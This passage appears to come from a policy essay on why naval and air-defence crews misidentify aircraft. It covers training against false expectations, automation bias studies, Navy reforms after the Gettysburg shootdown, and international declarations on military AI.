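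Delay is a more serious problem. A missile flying at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles in a minute, and a captain who waits for an argument to end may lose the ship. The crew can limit the delay by preparing to fire while someone makes one specific check by a set deadline. The crew of the Coontz did something similar when an Iraqi jet approached in 1987.

Rogers had enough time for such a check. An officer called out "possible COMAIR" about three minutes before Rogers turned the key, and Rogers raised his hand in response. A rule that someone had to answer every challenge with the track's altitude history would have achieved more, and following it would have taken perhaps ten seconds.

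### Training without the expected attack

Training before deployment can also teach crews to question an expectation. If nearly every exercise ends in an attack, crews learn that a silent, approaching contact is usually an enemy. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained to react quickly to threats but had little practice at recognizing false alarms. Exercises that included airliners, friendly jets with broken transponders and false tracks would provide that practice without adding any delay to a real engagement.

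The best support comes from a small experiment outside the military. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people control a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterward, but they still did not check everything they should have.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the survey by Kahn and colleagues as evidence that training produces healthy skepticism. But the researchers did not test anyone both before and after training, so the cadets' better results may have other causes.

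An exercise program without attacks would create the opposite expectation, that contacts are harmless, which left the Stark undefended. Crews need to practice with both hostile and harmless contacts, and sometimes with an intelligence warning that turns out to be false. They also need to find out afterward what each contact was. Otherwise, a crew that shot down a harmless aircraft might leave the exercise believing it was an enemy.

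### What the Navy changed after the Gettysburg

Officials told TWZ that since the shootdown by the Gettysburg, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting problems with Aegis, including the IFF fault, and had begun 15 initiatives across its combat training organization. Breaking Defense reports that the Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure future training includes the lessons of such mishaps. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the investigation to dozens of units and commands, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

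If IFF (identification friend or foe) works, a missing friendly label should again be evidence that an aircraft isn't friendly, and joint training may make people more willing to correct another ship. The Navy has published no figures showing whether its crews now misidentify fewer aircraft. A senior official acknowledged that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had dealt with everything that could go wrong.

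Software fixes now reach ships faster than before. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who oversees the Navy's combat systems, said in April 2026 that automated testing had helped his office judge more quickly whether an update was ready for a ship already on deployment (quoted in Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). His main example was defense against drones, not the identification of friendly aircraft. A hurried change to a classification rule could also introduce a new error on every ship at once.

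Another American aircraft was responsible for the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, so the incident does not test these changes. A US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). On the day Central Command announced the cause, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term covers only attacks on American or allied forces by their own side, so it excludes airliners. Finding out whether the remedies are working will require more detailed records than this term provides.

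### What governments have asked for

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other governments have endorsed it. Its measures, which are not legally binding, include training the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. A separate measure is to minimize unintended bias in the AI itself.

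A navy could follow both passages and still miss the problem of shared expectations. It could test the aid on recorded tracks and teach its operators to question it, but never measure how often the aid and an operator misjudge the same aircraft. The declaration's call for rigorous testing would allow this measurement but doesn't specifically require it.

Drafts that governments negotiated at the UN in 2024 and 2025 concern weapons that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. An aid that only labels a contact falls outside that description, even if the crew nearly always accepts its label. Changing a Patriot battery's operating mode could therefore move it in or out of the category, even though the same classification rule would label its targets in both modes.
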